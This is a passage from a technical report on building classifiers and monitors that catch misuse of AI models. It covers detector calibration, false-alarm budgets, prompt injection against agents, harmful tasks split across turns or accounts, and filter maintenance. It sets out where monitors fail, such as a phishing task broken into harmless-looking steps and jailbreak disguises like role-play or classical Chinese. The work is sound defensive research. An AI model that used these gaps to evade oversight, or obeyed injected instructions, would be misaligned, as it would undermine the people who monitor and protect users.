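The developer therefore has to calibrate every detector on the same kind of traffic before combining them. This is hardest for the most severe harms, because examples are rare. A million prompts at the 2022 rates would contain about 170 hateful threats, and probably far fewer serious requests about biological weapons. Yet the right threshold for a very severe harm may be a probability of around 1%, so the developer needs to know whether a given score corresponds to 0.5% or 2%.

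### Categories that overlap

If a message can belong to several categories, even perfectly calibrated detectors for each category don't give the overall probability that it is harmful. Suppose a violence detector and a hate detector each give a message a probability of 0.3. The chance that it is harmful in at least one of these ways also depends on how the two labels are related.

| Relationship between the labels | Chance of any harm |
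|---|---|
| Always occur together | 30% |
| Independent | 51% |
| Never occur together | 60% |

If wrongly blocking a message is as bad as wrongly passing one, the system should pass the message in the first case and block it in the other two. The two scores are the same in all three cases, so they aren't enough to determine whether to block the message.

Dembczyński and colleagues distinguish two kinds of label dependence. Labels are marginally dependent if they tend to occur together across a whole collection of messages, as hate and violence might. They are conditionally dependent if they are still related once the content of a particular message is known. Either can exist without the other. The decision about a message depends on the conditional kind, which a developer can't infer from how often the labels occur together in the training data.

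Under the cost-weighted rule, if the costs of different harms add up, the expected cost of passing a message is still p₁c₁ + … + pₙcₙ, however the labels are related. (The costs may not add up when the harm arises only from a combination of categories.) Dependence affects only the other side of the comparison, through p₀, which is no longer 1 minus the sum of the other probabilities. This hardly matters for rare and very costly harms. If two detectors each give 1%, p₀ is between 98% and 99%, and the difference will almost never change the decision. For ambiguous messages and moderate costs, the developer needs a separate estimate of p₀, which a safe-or-unsafe output like LionGuard 2's can supply if it is calibrated.

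Whether separate classifiers can match a joint one also depends on how the developer counts errors. Dembczyński and colleagues show that if a test counts errors label by label, the best prediction requires only each label's own probability, so separate classifiers can in principle do as well as a joint one. If a prediction counts as right only when every label is right, as in OpenAI's test of several policies at once, the best prediction can depend on the probabilities of whole combinations of labels. A classifier that is ideal for one measure can do badly on the other.

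Here, "in principle" means with unlimited data and flexible models. With limited data, a joint model can still do better, because what it learns about one label can help it predict related ones. *From Multi-label Learning to Cross-Domain Transfer* (2022) notes that joint models have often beaten separate ones even on measures that don't require modeling the dependence between labels.

### Dividing a false-alarm budget

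Many developers would rather fix an acceptable number of false alarms than put a price on each one. If the total budget is a share α of harmless messages, a bank can give each detector its own limit αₖ and stay within the budget as long as

α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ ≤ α.

This works regardless of how the false alarms overlap. An equal split is simple but usually wasteful, because allowing another hundred false alarms may improve detection a lot in one category and barely at all in another.

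Suppose a developer allows up to 1,000 false alarms per million messages. The traffic includes 10 requests about biological weapons and 400 spam requests. Each missed weapons request counts as 100 units of harm, and each missed spam request counts as 1. The recall figures in the table are invented.

| False alarms: biology | False alarms: spam | Biology recall | Spam recall | Cost prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
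| 250 | 750 | 60% | 80% | 920 |
| 500 | 500 | 75% | 70% | 1,030 |
| 750 | 250 | 85% | 50% | 1,050 |

The developer should allow more false alarms in biology and fewer in the other category until one more false alarm would prevent the same amount of harm in either. Someone who counted only caught messages would choose the first row, which catches 326, over the last, which catches about 209.

With calibrated probabilities, the developer doesn't have to divide the budget by hand. The system can compute one ratio for every message,

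(p₁c₁ + … + pₙcₙ) / p₀,

and block when it exceeds a single cut-off. The developer raises the cut-off until the system flags only the permitted share of harmless traffic. For a given number of false alarms, this prevents the most expected cost. It is the cost-weighted rule again, with the budget determining b. If the probabilities are somewhat wrong, the system spends false alarms on the wrong categories, but the total stays within the limit as long as future traffic resembles the sample.

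Srivastava and Paul also set their false-alarm limit on a combined score rather than on each detector. With a 10% limit, their system flagged between 6.5% and 7.6% of honest sessions in three repetitions. A 1% limit for outright blocks failed in two of the three, because many honest sessions tied for the highest score and no cut-off could separate them.

Some systems need a second budget for human review. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) uses two thresholds and sends cases that score between them to human reviewers. It chooses the pair that gives the most correct decisions without exceeding the reviewers' capacity. Review can cost more than the mistakes it prevents. In Srivastava and Paul's data, one review cost 143 times the median payment of $0.007.

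A limit on total false alarms can also leave one group with most of them. If 1% of messages are about chemistry and all the false alarms fall on these, a total rate of 0.1% means the filter blocks one in ten harmless chemistry questions. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), which studies monitors for AI agents, describes two alternatives, a limit that every group must meet or a separate budget for each group. Both require enough harmless and harmful examples from every group to set and check the thresholds. The paper's experiments had too few for several groups, so it reports results by group without claiming to control them.

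## Harms that fall between categories

A threshold for fraud or biology only helps with messages that some detector identifies as fraud or biology. A harmful request can get a low score from every detector even when each one works as its developer intended. The table distinguishes five situations in which harms don't match the categories.

| Situation | Example | Single classifier | Detector bank |
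|---|---|---|---|
| No category names the harm | An AI agent obeys an instruction that a stranger put in an email | May flag it if it resembles a known harm | Has no detector for it |
| Two categories border on it | A deceptive message that contains no malware | Has no internal border, but may have learned from conflicting labels | Passes it if both sets of rules exclude it |
| Several categories apply | A threat that is also hateful | Blocks it if the overall score is high enough | Has several chances to catch it |
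| Only the combination is harmful | A phishing attempt made of ordinary tasks | Reads all the parts but may not have learned what they add up to | May find each part acceptable |
| The harm is spread over turns, sessions or accounts | A series of fraudulent job applications | Misses it if it reads one message at a time | Misses it for the same reason |

### Harms that nobody listed

Developers can't list every harm in advance, so they have to choose how a classifier should handle harmful content that fits none of its categories. Meta trained Llama Guard to label such content safe. *ProGuard* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier for text and images that was trained to label it unsafe and indicate that the list has no category for it.

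During training, the researchers removed random categories from the list. If the correct category was missing, the model earned half a point for identifying that it was missing and up to another half point for suggesting a name close to the missing one's. For the test, they removed half the categories from each of seven datasets and asked several models whether each unsafe item fit any of the remaining categories.

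| Model | Aegis 2.0 (F1) | OpenAI's moderation examples (F1) | Range over all seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProGuard, 7 billion parameters | 63.6% | 67.9% | 57–68% |
| ProGuard, 3 billion parameters | 55.4% | 39.2% | 39–55% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35.7% | 33.9% | 32–57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.8% | 27.5% | 15–43% |

The two general-purpose models tended to force items into one of the remaining categories. ProGuard did this less, but its scores were still poor. If half of the items belonged to removed categories, and F1 was calculated with those as the cases to find, a model that always answered "not on the list" would have 100% recall and 50% precision. Its F1 would be 67%, about as good as ProGuard's best result.

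All the items in this test were unsafe, so it measures how well the models label harm rather than whether they catch it. On ordinary safe-or-unsafe tests with text prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 89.8% F1, almost the same as the larger ProGuard model. A filter that puts a new kind of harm in the wrong category can still block it, but the error matters when the system's response depends on the category, or when a developer tracks the number of flags in each category to spot new kinds of misuse. The removed categories were also familiar ones, such as fraud and self-harm, which were probably in all the models' training data.

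Prompt injection is closer to a real case of an unlisted harm. An attacker puts an instruction in a web page, email or other material that an AI agent reads, and the agent follows it as if it came from the user. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, neither of which has a category for an agent that obeys such an instruction. With each classifier's threshold set to flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts, Llama Guard 4 caught 49% of the successful injections and the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard caught 24%. On another set of harmful agent tasks, with goals such as stealing passwords, they caught 83% and 69%.

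Pramod and colleagues attribute the drop to the classifiers' fixed categories. Their test may exaggerate the drop, because the harmless transcripts also contain the attacker's instruction, which the agent reads and ignores. A classifier that reacts to alarming words will give both kinds of transcript a high score. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a single classifier will catch whatever the list of categories leaves out. Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard both cover many harms, but they missed at least half of the cases.

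### Borders between two detectors

A developer with separate detectors has to decide what each one covers. In July 2026 Anthropic published the intended scope of the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5, including a list of related topics that they don't cover. The list includes fraud and scams, "including social engineering without malware or other cyber context". (Social engineering means manipulating people into giving up information or access.) It also includes cheating in games, web scraping, solving captchas, and general financial and cryptocurrency crime. Anthropic says that separate classifiers block some of these topics and that it doesn't consider others harmful, but the list doesn't identify which. Anthropic's internal rules may be more precise.

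Anthropic has good reason to exclude them. A cyber classifier that also had to judge every sales pitch and investment offer would raise more false alarms, and its developers would need experts in consumer fraud. Sharma and colleagues found that their chemical-weapons detector became more robust when they trained it to ignore other harms. But this training also makes gaps in the written rules more serious, because if the cyber rules exclude a harm and the fraud rules don't include it, both detectors learn to ignore it.

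A message that leads readers to a fake sign-in page but contains no malware seems to fall outside the cyber classifiers' scope. But Anthropic lists the theft of login details among the activities those classifiers should block, and a sign-in page might count as "other cyber context". Two careful people labeling training examples could disagree about it. If the cyber team leaves such messages to the fraud team, and the fraud team's rules cover only attempts to obtain money, neither team's classifier will flag them.

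A single classifier that only flags content as harmful doesn't have to distinguish fraud from cyber harms. It still has to separate harmful content from harmless content, and datasets differ on where that line falls. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compares several classifiers on Aegis, a set of prompts with fairly strict labels, and on OpenAI's moderation examples, which have more permissive labels.

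| Classifier | Aegis (F1) | OpenAI's moderation examples (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 89.4% | 72.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 71.5% | 79.5% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 70.3% | 82.1% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, strict mode | 90.8% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, loose mode | 76.3% | 80.7% |

WildGuard is the best of the three older models on the Aegis dataset and the worst on OpenAI's, because it catches the right things by Aegis's standards but flags too much by OpenAI's. Developers who combine several public classifiers, or train each detector on a different public dataset, will therefore get detectors that differ in strictness. If they instead pool the datasets to train a single classifier, similar messages may carry opposite labels.

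The Qwen team added a third label, "Controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on whose rules apply. To find such content, they split the training data in half and trained a stricter and a more permissive model on each half. Each pair then labelled the other half, and the team marked an item as controversial if the two labels differed. Qwen3Guard treats these items as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode.

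The label helped on both datasets. A version without it scored 86.1% on Aegis and 70.2% on OpenAI's examples. At the same stage of training, the version with the label scored 90.9% and 80.2% in the better mode for each dataset. This comparison favors the version with the label, because the team picked the better mode after seeing the results. But a developer who knows how strict its policy is could make the same choice in advance.

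The datasets' labels differed more for requests than for answers. The Qwen team suspects that some datasets label borderline requests safe because the model is expected to answer them safely, while others label them unsafe to stop the risk at the source. If that is right, checking answers as well as requests should reduce the harm from a badly drawn line between safe and unsafe requests. The "Controversial" label marks doubt about whether content is harmful, so it doesn't settle which detector should handle a message. A phishing message, for example, is plainly harmful whichever team is responsible for it.

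### Several categories at once

In GuardZoo, a benchmark by Mo and colleagues, 35.17% of unsafe items belong to more than one category of harm. The share would presumably have been higher if the team hadn't reduced 19 categories to 15 by merging some that often occurred together, such as hate speech and discrimination. The figure comes from test collections, so it may not match the share in ordinary traffic.

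Overlap is the easiest of the five situations for a detector bank. If two detectors each catch 80% of overlapping messages and their misses are independent, together they catch 96%. If both miss the same messages, they still catch 80%. Systems that must choose a single label for each message are weaker here, because they can split their probability between two harms.

Overlap between categories causes more trouble after a request is flagged. Suppose a developer sends cyber requests to a weaker model and refuses biology requests. The developer then needs a rule for which response takes priority when a request falls into both categories. The stricter response is the obvious choice when both detectors exist to prevent misuse. It works less well when a user threatens someone else and also talks about suicide, because a bare refusal would withhold the support that the self-harm detector is meant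 to trigger. Developers need such a rule whether they use one classifier or many, as long as the system names categories. A yes-or-no classifier avoids the conflict only because it can't trigger different responses for different harms.

### Harm that lies in the combination

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to collect the names of a hospital's staff from its public website, write a message in the hospital's voice asking them to confirm their accounts, and build a sign-in page. Each task is a common request, but together they could be an attempt to steal passwords.

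A privacy detector can allow the first task because the names are already public. A fraud detector can allow the second because organizations send such messages all the time and this one doesn't ask for money. A cyber detector can allow the third because building a sign-in page is ordinary web development. Anthropic's published scope would permit this outcome because it treats gathering public information about people as a low-risk activity that it often allows, and it excludes web scraping.

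Adding up the detectors' scores may not help, even if every score is perfectly calibrated. The numbers below are invented. In this example, each detector judges only the part of a request that concerns it, and the only harmful requests are eight phishing attempts, each containing all three parts.

| Content of the request | Detector | Requests per million | Phishing attempts | Probability of harm |
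|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names from a public staff page | Privacy | 1,000 | 8 | 0.8% |
| Message in an organization's voice | Fraud | 3,000 | 8 | 0.27% |
| Sign-in page | Cyber | 5,000 | 8 | 0.16% |
| All three | None | 20 | 8 | 40% |

The three scores add up to about 1.2%, but the true probability is 40%. The cost-weighted rule for combining categories would also underestimate the risk, because it uses the same small numbers. The developer could lower the cut-off for the sum to 1.2%, but the system would then also block every request that any single detector gives a 1.2% chance of being harmful. That could include a large share of ordinary questions about privacy, scams and computer security.

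The missing information is how the parts relate to one another. In a simple statistical model, let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be 1 if the request contains the corresponding part and 0 if it doesn't. A bank that adds up its detectors' results computes something like

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃,

where b is a constant and the w's are weights. To represent a danger that appears only when all three parts are present, the score needs another term:

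score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + v x₁x₂x₃.

The developer can estimate v only from requests that contain all three parts, because no single detector's training data determines it. There are only 20 of these requests per million, so there will be few examples unless someone writes them on purpose.

A single classifier can in principle learn such a term, because it reads all the parts together. But if nearly all its harmful training examples contain a passage that is alarming by itself, it will mostly learn to recognize alarming passages. This may help explain why classifiers caught so few of the tasks in *AgentHazard*, even when they read all the harmless-looking steps together. To do better, a single classifier needs training examples of harmful combinations, along with harmless combinations of the same parts.

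Those harmless examples matter because 12 of the 20 requests in the table are legitimate. The hospital's own web contractor might ask for the same three things to launch a new staff portal. To tell the contractor from the thief, the system has to know who controls the page and whether the hospital approved it. Anthropic similarly says that the difference between legitimate and harmful security testing often lies in who is doing it and with what authorization. The request may not include this information. A classifier can then at most flag the combination as risky, so that the agent asks for confirmation or the system checks the customer's identity.

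When a system uses several detectors, each can also read the whole request, and a fraud detector trained on complete phishing attempts might well catch this request. The system fails when its developers write each detector's rules and choose its examples as if every harm stayed within one category.

### A general detector behind the specialists

The most direct remedy is to keep the specialists and add a detector with a broad idea of harm, which can flag anything they pass. Its value depends on how much it catches of what they miss. If the specialists have recall r and the general detector catches a share g of the remaining harm, total recall is

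r + (1 − r)g.

Suppose the specialized classifiers together catch 90% of harmful content. Adding a general classifier that also catches 90% would raise the total to 99% if its misses were independent of theirs. If it was trained on the same examples and catches only 30% of what they miss, the total is 93%. In either case, its false alarms add to theirs.

Published results, including those for LionGuard 2's general output, leave g mostly unknown. The single classifiers that Mo and colleagues trained matched their specialists at telling harmful content from harmless, so one of them would make a decent second check for the harms on the list. But the team didn't measure how many of the specialists' misses the single classifiers caught.

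For harms that aren't on the list, the question developers ask the general detector seems to matter a lot. Pramod and colleagues gave Gemma 4, a general-purpose model from Google, the full history of an agent's work and tried two instructions. The first was to judge whether the tasks in the conversation, taken together, had a malicious purpose, and the second was to judge whether the agent's latest action was suspicious. The first was useless for detecting prompt injection, because even its strictest threshold flagged 63% of the harmless transcripts. The second caught 99.7% of the attacks while flagging no more than 10% of the harmless transcripts. It also did almost as well as the first on harmful tasks that the user had split into several requests, catching 94.3% compared with 95.6%.

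Part of this contrast comes from how the researchers define harm. They count a transcript as harmless if the agent ignored the attacker's instruction, but many developers would want to know about the instruction anyway. Even so, the second version caught nearly every case although it had no category for prompt injection, while Llama Guard 4's fixed list of harms had kept it from doing the same. Gemma 4 had also written the transcripts, which could have given it an advantage, but GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5 caught about 97% and 98% of cases when given the same instruction.

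Small models did much worse. Among four sizes of Qwen3.5, recall on prompt injection rose steadily with the number of parameters.

| Parameters | Recall |
|---|---|
| 2 billion | 46.3% |
| 4 billion | 72.9% |
| 9 billion | 87.8% |
| 27 billion | 99.8% |

A good general detector takes a lot of computation to run because it has to check everything the specialized classifiers have passed, which is nearly all traffic. A lightweight first stage would reduce the computation, but it might let through the harms that nobody listed. A developer could instead use the general detector only for agents that can send messages, spend money or change files, where an unforeseen harm would do the most damage.

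### Written scopes and tests for the borders

A remedy that takes less work is to write one scope document for all the detectors. For every topic that one detector excludes, the developer would have to either name the detector that covers it or state that the topic is allowed. This should help the people who write rules and label examples see gaps, such as one between fraud and cyber.

Giving a trained classifier a better list seems less likely to close the gap. Pramod and colleagues replaced Llama Guard 4's own categories with a policy list written for their benchmark. Recall on harmful tasks split into several requests rose from 83.4% to 89.5%, a useful gain, but recall on prompt injection rose only from 49.1% to 52.0%. In tests by Li and colleagues, classifiers often kept the same verdict after the relevant rule was removed, which also suggests that written rules have limited influence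 on a trained model. A scope document probably has most of its effect earlier, when developers use it to decide what goes into the training data.

Developers can check whether the document has worked by testing the bank on cases at the borders between categories. Ordinary tests of each detector can miss these cases. Suppose 200 harmful messages fall between fraud and cyber. The fraud team's rules cover 80, the cyber team's rules cover another 80, and neither covers the remaining 40.

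| Group of messages | Messages | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by the fraud rules | 80 | 76 | 95% |
| Covered by the cyber rules | 80 | 76 | 95% |
| Covered by neither | 40 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 200 | 152 | 76% |

Both teams can truthfully report a recall of 95%, because each tests its detector only on the messages its own rules cover. To find the 40 missed messages, someone has to write test cases without regard to the existing rules and count how many get past every detector. This person should also write harmless versions of the cases, or the teams may make both detectors too strict.

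The number of possible combinations grows quickly as developers add categories. Fourteen categories form 91 pairs and 364 groups of three, so developers can't test every combination thoroughly. They could start with pairs that share methods, such as fraud and cyberattacks, and with combinations that have appeared in real incidents.

Training on border cases can also make a classifier flag more content that doesn't belong to the category in question. The examples of neighbouring categories that doubled Shieldstral's recall on an unfamiliar taxonomy also reduced its precision from about 91% to about 76%, judging by its F1 score. The experiment tested whether the model could apply narrow categories correctly. A developer of a detector bank would also want to know how many harmful messages still match no category.

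### Reading the whole conversation

Some harmful tasks are spread over several requests that each look ordinary. A classifier that reads only the latest message has little evidence of the harm, whether it covers one harm or all of them. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on 582 harmful tasks of 3 to 13 requests each, and on 583 harmless tasks of the same form. Gemma 4 acted as the agent and simulated the results of its tools, so no real system was involved.

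They measured recall and whether the first flag was timely. A flag was timely if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and no later than the action that achieved the user's overall goal. The table shows results for Gemma 4 as the monitor on these tasks and a harder version of them, with at most 10% of harmless conversations flagged.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Recall | Timely first flag |
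|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The whole conversation, for its overall purpose | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The whole conversation, for the latest action | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Suspicious passages quoted from the whole conversation | 93.2% | 49.5% |

The gain in recall is large and probably real. On all nine models that the researchers tried with both methods, reading the whole conversation separated harmful tasks from harmless ones better than reading one message. The timing figures are less certain because the researchers chose the threshold that gave each monitor its best result. When they fixed the thresholds in advance, the timely share for Gemma 4 fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

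Nearly all the untimely flags came too early. The researchers examined 21 early flags and found that 18 concerned preparation for the harmful act, such as drafting a phishing message. Two more concerned steps that were already harmful, and only one was unjustified. The researchers' definition counts a draft as harmless until someone sends it, but a developer who wants to protect the hospital's staff would probably be happy to stop the agent at the draft.

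The false alarms are a bigger obstacle. A 10% limit on false alarms is 200 times the share of live traffic that Anthropic's 2026 filter flagged. The monitors would probably flag less of ordinary traffic, because the harmless tasks in this test resemble the harmful ones in form. They still couldn't block conversations without a second check. Stricter limits were often impossible to set because so many conversations had the same high score. With a 2% limit, five of the six main combinations of monitor and threat had no usable threshold for Gemma 4.

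The monitors also flagged many conversations in which the agent refused. The researchers copied the harmful conversations and changed each copy so that the agent refused at the point where it had first done something harmful. Monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of these copies on most models, usually because of something earlier in the conversation. These flags are mistakes if their purpose is to block harmful actions, but a developer might still want to know that the user tried to get the agent to do harm.

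Reading more text also costs more. If a monitor starts from the beginning for every new message, a conversation of n messages with L tokens each requires it to process

L × n(n + 1) / 2

tokens. For 50 messages of 200 tokens, that is 255,000 tokens, compared with 10,000 if it reads each message once. A classifier that keeps its earlier calculations and adds only the new text avoids most of this repetition. Developers may not need to train a new classifier for the purpose, either. Cunningham and colleagues built their exchange classifier by using an existing input classifier without any special training for the new task.

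### Looking across requests and accounts

Even a monitor that reads the whole conversation can't detect harm spread over several conversations. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people who used language models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. Help with a cover letter or an interview question is harmless by itself, and only the pattern of requests reveals the fraud. The paper proposes that the developer keep a record of each account's past requests and answers, look for signs of misuse that build up over time, and block the account if the evidence is strong enough. This works only if the user keeps the same account.

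*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that also compares requests from different accounts. An ordinary monitor first scores how suspicious each new request is. The system then turns the request and its context into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups it with similar earlier requests. If the request is suspicious by itself, or the highest scores in its group add up to more than a set amount, a language model reads the most suspicious requests together and decides whether they belong to one harmful project.

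Adding up weak scores failed in the hospital example, and this system does it too, but here a high total doesn't block anything. It only causes a language model to read the pieces side by side, and that model can consider how they fit together. The same approach would suit a detector bank if the bank pools its scores. If the privacy, fraud and cyber detectors each kept separate records, none would collect all the pieces of a phishing attempt.

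The researchers tested the monitor on cyberattack exercises that they had split across separate accounts and hidden among harmless conversations with coding agents and chatbots. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations with at least one refusal.

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | False-positive rate |
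|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Comparing accounts helped in both settings. When harmless conversations outnumbered attack conversations 100 to 1, the new monitor could catch 85% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 4.3%, compared with 9.01% for the ordinary monitor at the same detection rate. The extra delay was negligible for about 99% of requests because the system compares each new request with a limited number of groups instead of every past conversation. The monitor also caught repeated jailbreak attempts, because attackers tend to reuse variations of the same prompt.

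Brown and colleagues conclude that the method helps catch distributed misuse but doesn't solve the problem. The monitor performed worse when harmless traffic rose from 10 to 100 times the attack traffic, and real attacks are much rarer than 1 in 100 conversations. With a false-positive rate of 1.47%, it would also refuse requests in 14,700 of every million harmless conversations. For now, the results better support using such a monitor to choose conversations for closer review than letting it refuse requests by itself.

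Reviewing requests across accounts also reduces users' privacy. A filter that checks one message can delete it immediately, but this monitor has to store suspicious requests from many users and send them together to another model. Pramod and colleagues describe monitoring as a form of surveillance even though their monitors read only one conversation at a time. A developer who compares accounts has to decide how long to keep the records, who may read them, and what evidence justifies acting against someone whose own requests all looked harmless.

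## What each design costs to maintain

Closing a gap between two categories, such as fraud and cyberattacks, takes new rules, examples and tests, and someone has to keep them up to date. Most of this work grows with the number of harms rather than the number of models, so a developer can't avoid it by training a single classifier. The two designs differ more in how much the developer has to retrain and retest when something changes.

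### What each harm needs

| Item | What it involves | What several harms can share |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | What to block, what to allow and which topics belong to another category | General principles |
| Training data | Harmful examples in every format and language the filter covers | Disguises, such as role-play |
| Near-miss harmless examples | Harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones | Very little |
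| Test set | Examples kept out of training | Ordinary harmless traffic |
| Threshold | A cut-off that suits the harm and the current traffic | The total false-alarm budget |
| Red-teaming | People or programs that look for ways past the filter | Attack methods |
| Appeals route | A way for users to report wrongful blocks | The whole process, except expert judgement |
| Owner | Someone who settles unclear cases and approves changes | Engineering staff |

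Detecting even one kind of harm can take a lot of testing and training. Kramár and colleagues tested Google DeepMind's cyber detector on nine kinds of examples, four harmless and five harmful, including long conversations, jailbreaks and attacks hidden in very long texts. The simplest probe missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of those hidden in long texts. Training on long texts fixed a similar problem in a more complex probe, but made training 22 times as expensive. Probes trained only on short texts were nearly as accurate when they scored a long text by its most suspicious passages.

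Each language and product a filter covers multiplies the testing it needs. Nandwana and colleagues point out that content about dating may be fine in a product for adults but not in one for under-18s. A filter with 14 categories, 10 languages and 3 products has 420 combinations, and 200 test examples for each would make 84,000. A small classifier like GLiGuard could process them all in under 40 minutes. Labelling them is the expensive part, because three policy experts judged each example in Roblox's test set, and at that rate 84,000 examples would take about 250,000 judgements.

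A single model can make it easier to cover many languages. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes how Jigsaw, a unit of Google, built one model to score comments for toxicity in many languages, when developers commonly trained a separate model for each. Comments don't have to be sorted by language first, and the model can handle comments that mix several languages. The new model averaged 0.910 across twelve languages, on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.840 for a larger multilingual model that Jigsaw had tailored to online comments. The tailored model was slightly better in English (0.982 against 0.977).

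Jigsaw still had to test each language separately. *Toxic Bias* reports that Perspective's multilingual model gives German text much higher toxicity scores than text in other languages, and that this holds across various translations. A platform that used the same threshold for every language would therefore block more harmless comments in German.

### Three changes under each design

The table assumes that the single classifier learned its rules in training and that the bank has no router.

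| Change | Single classifier | Detector bank |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a category | Retrain the model and retest every category | Train and test one detector, then retest the total false-positive rate and the borders with nearby categories |
| Narrowing a rule | Relabel the affected examples, retrain the model and retest every category | Relabel the affected examples, retrain and retest one detector, then retest its borders |
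| Replacing the main model, if the filter reads text | Keep the classifier and retest it on the new model's answers | Keep the detectors and retest them on the new model's answers |
| Replacing the main model, if the filter uses probes | Retrain the probe and retest every category | Retrain and retest every probe |

The bank's advantage in the first two rows is small for harms with automatic tests, because rerunning them takes little effort. It is much larger when people have to do the testing, as they did for Anthropic's nuclear classifier.

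Retesting everything also produces false signs of trouble. If each of 420 tests has a 5% chance of falsely showing a drop, about 21 will show one, and someone has to investigate them.

### Adding a category

When a developer adds a category to a single classifier, the old training data may contain examples of the new harm labelled as safe. If the filter used to allow help with gambling, for instance, someone has to find and relabel those examples. If the developer uses a separate detector for each category instead, the existing detectors can stay as they are, because they don't need to detect gambling.

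Continuing to train the single classifier on examples of the new harm alone is a shortcut that risks catastrophic forgetting, which *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) defines as a loss of proficiency in old tasks when a model learns new ones. This is an extreme case of interference between harms, because the training leaves out the old examples that would normally counteract the damage. Kang and colleagues found that Llama Guard's hate-speech score dropped between versions, which may be a mild form of catastrophic forgetting.

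Mo and colleagues simulated the arrival of new harms by introducing their five domains one at a time, in the order agent safety, physical harm, social risks, cybersecurity and non-violent misconduct. They fine-tuned single classifiers with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters on each new domain. For RouteGuard, they trained a new specialist with 0.6 billion parameters for each domain and left the earlier specialists unchanged. They then updated the router with a 20% sample from all the domains introduced so far.

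After these updates, the single classifiers got worse at naming categories, on both macro and micro F1. RouteGuard kept more of its performance, as expected, since most of its weights don't change.

However, the comparison gives RouteGuard an advantage, because its router trained on old examples at every step while the single classifiers trained only on the new domain. The router needs those examples. Without them, it might stop recognizing cyberattacks and sending them to the cyber specialist, which would then be useless even if it still worked well. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on these old examples and say that the experiment doesn't test learning without old data. They also say that other ways of grouping the harms or training the router might work better, and that their tests on unfamiliar sources don't cover new languages or fast-emerging threats.

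New specialists may need existing training data too. RouteGuard trains each specialist to output "none" for harmless content and for harms from other domains, which requires examples of both. The older specialists were not trained on the new harm, so they might flag it under one of their own categories.

A fairer test would give the single classifiers the same 20% of old data, or retrain them on everything. When Mo and colleagues trained both systems on all the domains at once, RouteGuard-4B led the single 4B classifier by only 0.3 points of macro F1. They object to full retraining because it is too expensive and requires the developer to check all the old categories again. The first objection is weak here, since their training set has only about 20,600 examples. The second is stronger, for the reasons already given.

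Training on old and new material together can prevent forgetting. Pham and colleagues report that UniGuard learned to judge agent logs and custom rules without losing its ability to judge ordinary prompts and answers.

### Retraining one model on everything

Sangfor, a Chinese security company, fully retrains the single classifier in its commercial filter whenever it adds a new threat. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes six of these updates between April and June 2026. In each one, staff confirmed the threat and supplied at least 30 examples. AI agents then wrote about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless, and kept 50–70% of them, including all those that the current classifier got wrong or classified with low confidence. Sangfor then used the data kept from every round so far to train a new 1.7-billion-parameter classifier,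 starting from the original base model.

A new version could replace the old one only if its F1 on the new threat was at least 95% and its F1 on each earlier threat had fallen by no more than 5 points. The table shows F1 scores for the six threats in the order they arrived.

| Threat | Type | Original version | After its own update | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | Disguise | 72.7% | 96.7% | 96.2% |
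| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | Harm | 21.6% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | Harm | 61.0% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Help with gambling | Harm | 52.4% | 98.6% | 98.2% |
| Role-play | Disguise | 84.1% | 98.4% | 97.9% |
| Requests in mathematical symbols | Disguise | 58.0% | 97.0% | 97.0% |

No threat's score fell by more than 0.6 points between the update that added the threat and the final version. On six public benchmarks, the final version scored about the same as the original or better. But the classifier's F1 on OpenAI's moderation examples dropped from 77.8% to 73.8% with the gambling update, and later recovered to 76.8%. A developer that tested only the threats from earlier updates could miss a drop like this.

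The 5-point limit also applies only to the change from one version to the next, so small losses could add up over many updates. The scores measure only how well the classifier tells harmful content from harmless content, but the single classifiers in the RouteGuard experiment got worse mainly at naming categories.

A typical update took about 16 hours, including six hours of training on eight H100 chips, and needed about two hours of human work. Two of the six updates needed extra training and took about 24 hours. Sangfor's earlier manual process took 40 to 90 hours per threat, and its staff could handle only three or four threats a month. In two months, the new system dealt with 14 of 15 threats. Staff took over the other one, an attack in a language for which the AI agents wrote poor training data. Ming and colleagues still want people to confirm each threat, partly to stop attackers from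 slipping bad examples into the training data.

These figures are good evidence that retraining a small single classifier often is practical for a developer. They don't cover the upkeep of a detector bank, because Sangfor didn't run one.

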